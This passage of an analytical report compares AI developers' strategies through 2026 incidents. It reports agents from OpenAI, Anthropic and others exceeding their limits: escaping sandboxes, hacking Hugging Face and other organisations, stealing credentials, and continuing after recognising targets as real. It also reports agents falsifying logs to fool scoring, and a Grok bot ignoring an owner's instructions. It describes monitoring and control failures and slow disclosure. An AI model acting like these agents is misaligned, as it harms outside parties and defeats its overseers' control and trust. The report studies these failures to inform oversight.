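Even with better tests, the comparison between strategies would be very weak, because each strategy has only one clear example. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI differ in their priorities, but also in their age, leaders, wealth, staff and customers. Like Grok's earlier failures, xAI's scores could be explained equally well by Musk's preferences, the tiny safety team or the focus on compute. A second compute-led developer with a large safety team would help to separate these explanations, but there is none among the five.

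The evidence on cheating by xAI's models also comes from a single version of Grok, and Google's models vary enough that results from one model are weak evidence about a developer's strategy.

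## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about each strategy

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute measured how often AI agents cheat in simulations. During 2026, agents from at least four developers also got into real computer systems without permission, mostly during training or testing. These developers follow different strategies, so the incidents allow a rough comparison of how well each contained its agents, how soon it noticed an escape, and whom it told.

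### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form, and the other was an experimental model for internal research that it didn't plan to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in the models it sells.

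Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a shared service for installing software. Agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet instead of giving up on the tasks.

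OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly took part, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheating. Some refused, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

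Most of the agents already had the text they needed, because they had worked out from public code how to generate it. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. The attack could not have raised their scores. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators had reconstructed about 17,600 actions but probably couldn't see the agents' written reasoning.

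The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the tests. The agents also used an account at another company to store stolen material and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

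OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day.

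Training probably made this behaviour more likely. In a training run that contributed to the experimental model, some agents tried to complete tasks by searching for hidden files or probing the systems around them. The training rewarded these attempts, and they became more common. OpenAI also believes agents it trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

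### Anthropic's models and three organisations

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests, and it soon found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment.

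In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

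Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. In September it disclosed a fourth case.

### Cases with less public detail

In June an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company took 84 days to notify the Australian government. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company's agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The allegation may cover the Medicare case.

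OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on public websites. Fortune (2026) reported that when moderators of DseWiki, a German site, began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a link to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses connected with OpenAI. The outside researchers who found the messages concluded that OpenAI employees had probably noticed and shut the agents down. In a second report two days later, Fortune (2026) described more sites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents had edited almost 30 times. Agents had also queried a database of public crime figures using access codes that other people had left exposed, but the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database.

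A Gemini model reached three companies in May. A Meta model was also involved in an incident. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) connects incidents at all three developers to one outside supplier. A shared supplier could explain why competitors made similar mistakes, but not the escape that led to Hugging Face, because those agents got out through a service that OpenAI hosted itself.

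### How long discovery and disclosure took

Dashes mark missing dates.

| Event | Date of access | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one could not yet be reached | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Gemini model and three companies | May | – | – | – | – |
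| OpenAI's agents and DseWiki | By June | – | – | By 7 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | June | – | 84 days after access | – | – |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta model's incident | – | – | – | By 11 August | – |
| Anthropic's fourth case | – | – | – | September | Anthropic |
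| OpenAI agent and outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | – | September | OpenAI |

The notice to the Australian government came 84 days after a date in June, which puts it between 24 August and 22 September. OpenAI had known since 20 July, at least five weeks before the notice, that its agents could escape and attack outsiders. During those weeks, the Australian government could not use OpenAI's information to check what the agent had seen or block the route it had used to get in.

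During the 84 days, OpenAI may have been slow to notice the access, slow to tell anyone about it, or both. If the company found the access only in a later search of its logs, most of the delay came from poor monitoring, but if staff knew in June, most of it came from a decision not to report. The difference matters because better software could shorten the time to discovery, while a company that already knows about the access only has to be willing to report it.

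The people affected by Anthropic's earliest break-in waited even longer to be told. The break-in happened in April, and Anthropic sent notice on 27 July, at least 88 days later but only three days after it had identified all three cases. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face the next day.

### Misalignment or misconfiguration

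Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software through which a model acts). Claude's task was to attack, and it was wrongly told that it had no internet access. Anthropic also had not told Claude where it could and couldn't search. A human contestant with the same instructions might also have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise.

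This explanation accounts better for how the break-ins began than for how they continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It also tried several times to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Anthropic concedes that this fell short of good behaviour whatever the model believed.

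Only the newest of the three models stopped. This is at most weak evidence that newer models generally behave better, because the models had different tasks, and Anthropic itself warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. The cases also don't show that Claude would stay inside a properly closed sandbox, because it never had to break out of one.

OpenAI has a weaker case for calling its incident a configuration error, because its agents broke through controls that were working as designed, and some of them wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised before joining it. OpenAI blames both misalignment and missing safeguards, which seems right, since either better isolation or agents that stopped when a task was impossible would have prevented the attack. Anthropic's incidents also had both kinds of cause, although the configuration error played a larger part.

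### Why public use couldn't have caught these failures

Iterative deployment relies on finding problems after release, but most of these agents caused harm before they were released. Only a few OpenAI staff used the experimental model, so the company could not have learned about the model's problems from a larger public trial.

Tests are also more dangerous than ordinary use in some ways. Developers remove safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, give it tasks that require an attack, and run thousands of copies with little human attention. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. So the product-led company and the safety-led company both ran tests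 with fewer protections than their released products had.

OpenAI still has a good argument for learning from use, but it doesn't cover the threat to Hugging Face, which came from a model that had never been on sale. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Those measures protect people from vehicles that are already on public roads.

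Some failures do come to light in everyday use. Meta employees wrote more than two dozen internal posts about things that Meta's agent, Muse, had done without being asked, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. In one case, it read a private message in the encrypted app Signal and reminded the employee to answer. Meta called these isolated incidents. Such reports can help a developer fix an assistant, but they come from people who can see what it is doing on their own devices, whereas nobody at Hugging Face could see that the intruder was an OpenAI test.

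### What could have caught them

Isolation is the simplest protection, and it fits all three strategies. Anthropic admits that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. A sandbox with no outside connection is safer but less realistic, and agents may need to install software to do their tasks. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents found unknown flaws in it, so a developer also has to monitor what happens inside the sandbox.

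OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's coding work, but it didn't use it for the ExploitGym tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

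The escape of 20 September was an early test of these changes. An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Detection had improved greatly since July, but the response was still slow. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, staff took about four times as long as OpenAI's new rule allows. OpenAI was learning from its internal failures as it does from public releases, and in both cases it made corrections after the harm had occurred.

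Monitors can also miss things when agents alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents made the log show a different command from the one they ran. These changes were small and aimed at the scoring program, not at people. Still, a developer would be safer with a separate network traffic log that agents can't access.

Slower development would have helped most after 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a shared service but restarted its tests two days later. If the company had required a full explanation before restarting, its staff would probably have understood the message board, and the attack might not have happened. A safety-led company should find such a delay easier to accept. But Anthropic's open connection went unnoticed for about three months, and working more slowly wouldn't have revealed it unless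 someone had looked.

A compute-led company has the resources to monitor every run, but also to carry out many more of them. At the rate Anthropic found, a million test runs would include about 43 with break-ins. Doubling the number of runs would double the number with break-ins unless the company also improved its isolation.

Outside review began only after the damage was done. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI limited them mostly to the week of the attack, excluded the later intrusion into its own systems, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they noted. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, which would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the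 behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

Inc. Russia reports that the OpenAI pilot that admitted METR and Apollo Research in November also includes two other research groups, and gives participants access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. This is much more access than the July investigators had. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or to protect trade secrets, so the company still controls what the groups can examine.

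### Whether safety-led practice made a difference

Anthropic's safety-led strategy did not prevent break-ins. The earliest came more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company began its review only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring or a more thorough reading of the logs would have exposed the problem sooner.

The case that safety-led practice brought earlier disclosure is stronger when it rests on what Anthropic did after discovering the intrusions. The two organisations it reached had not noticed them, so Anthropic could probably have kept them quiet, but it published them within a week of finding them. OpenAI took only one day to disclose its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack after discovering it, but it had less choice. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The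 Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose its agents' activity on the German wiki, where nobody had yet identified them.

That is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, though it comes largely from one review that Anthropic itself conducted and described. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI adopted a policy of leaning towards disclosure even when it is unsure how important an incident is.

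California blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested the claim. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

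A product-led strategy doesn't fully explain that decision either. OpenAI didn't plan to sell the experimental model that drove the attack, so a launch date can't have been the direct reason for hurrying. Competition to build more capable research models is a more likely source of pressure, and Anthropic faces it too.

### Why incident counts can't rank the companies

The number of incidents at OpenAI depends on who is counting and what they count. By mid-November the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control, but California says the company admitted to more than 80. An agent can escape its limits without breaking into anything, so these were not 80 successful attacks. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A company that investigates every suspicious connection will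 have a much larger total than one that counts only confirmed break-ins.

A careful company can also look worse because it searches harder. Suppose one developer runs a million tests, reviews them all and finds 40 break-ins. Another runs 100,000 tests that include 20 break-ins, but reviews only 5% of them and finds one. The second developer's agents break in five times as often per test, but it reports one incident while the first reports 40. To rank the two, an outsider would need to know how many tests each ran, what share it reviewed, and what it counted as an incident. Even then, the comparison would be unfair if one company tested its agents on much harder attacks. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is useful because it provides part of the information needed for such a comparison, for one set of tests.

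The lack of a reported break-in during xAI's testing is weak evidence that its agents are well contained. At Anthropic's rate, a company that reviewed 10,000 independent runs would have about a 65% chance of finding no break-in. xAI's tiny safety team and Grok's frequent cheating also give little reason for confidence. xAI may also run fewer tests of this kind, which would give its agents fewer chances to break in but leave the company knowing less about its models.

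NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on NewCore employees' accounts, including email and calendars. None succeeded. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. NewCore has a commercial interest in such findings, but it could observe the attempts on its own accounts, whereas outsiders have no comparable view of xAI's training runs.
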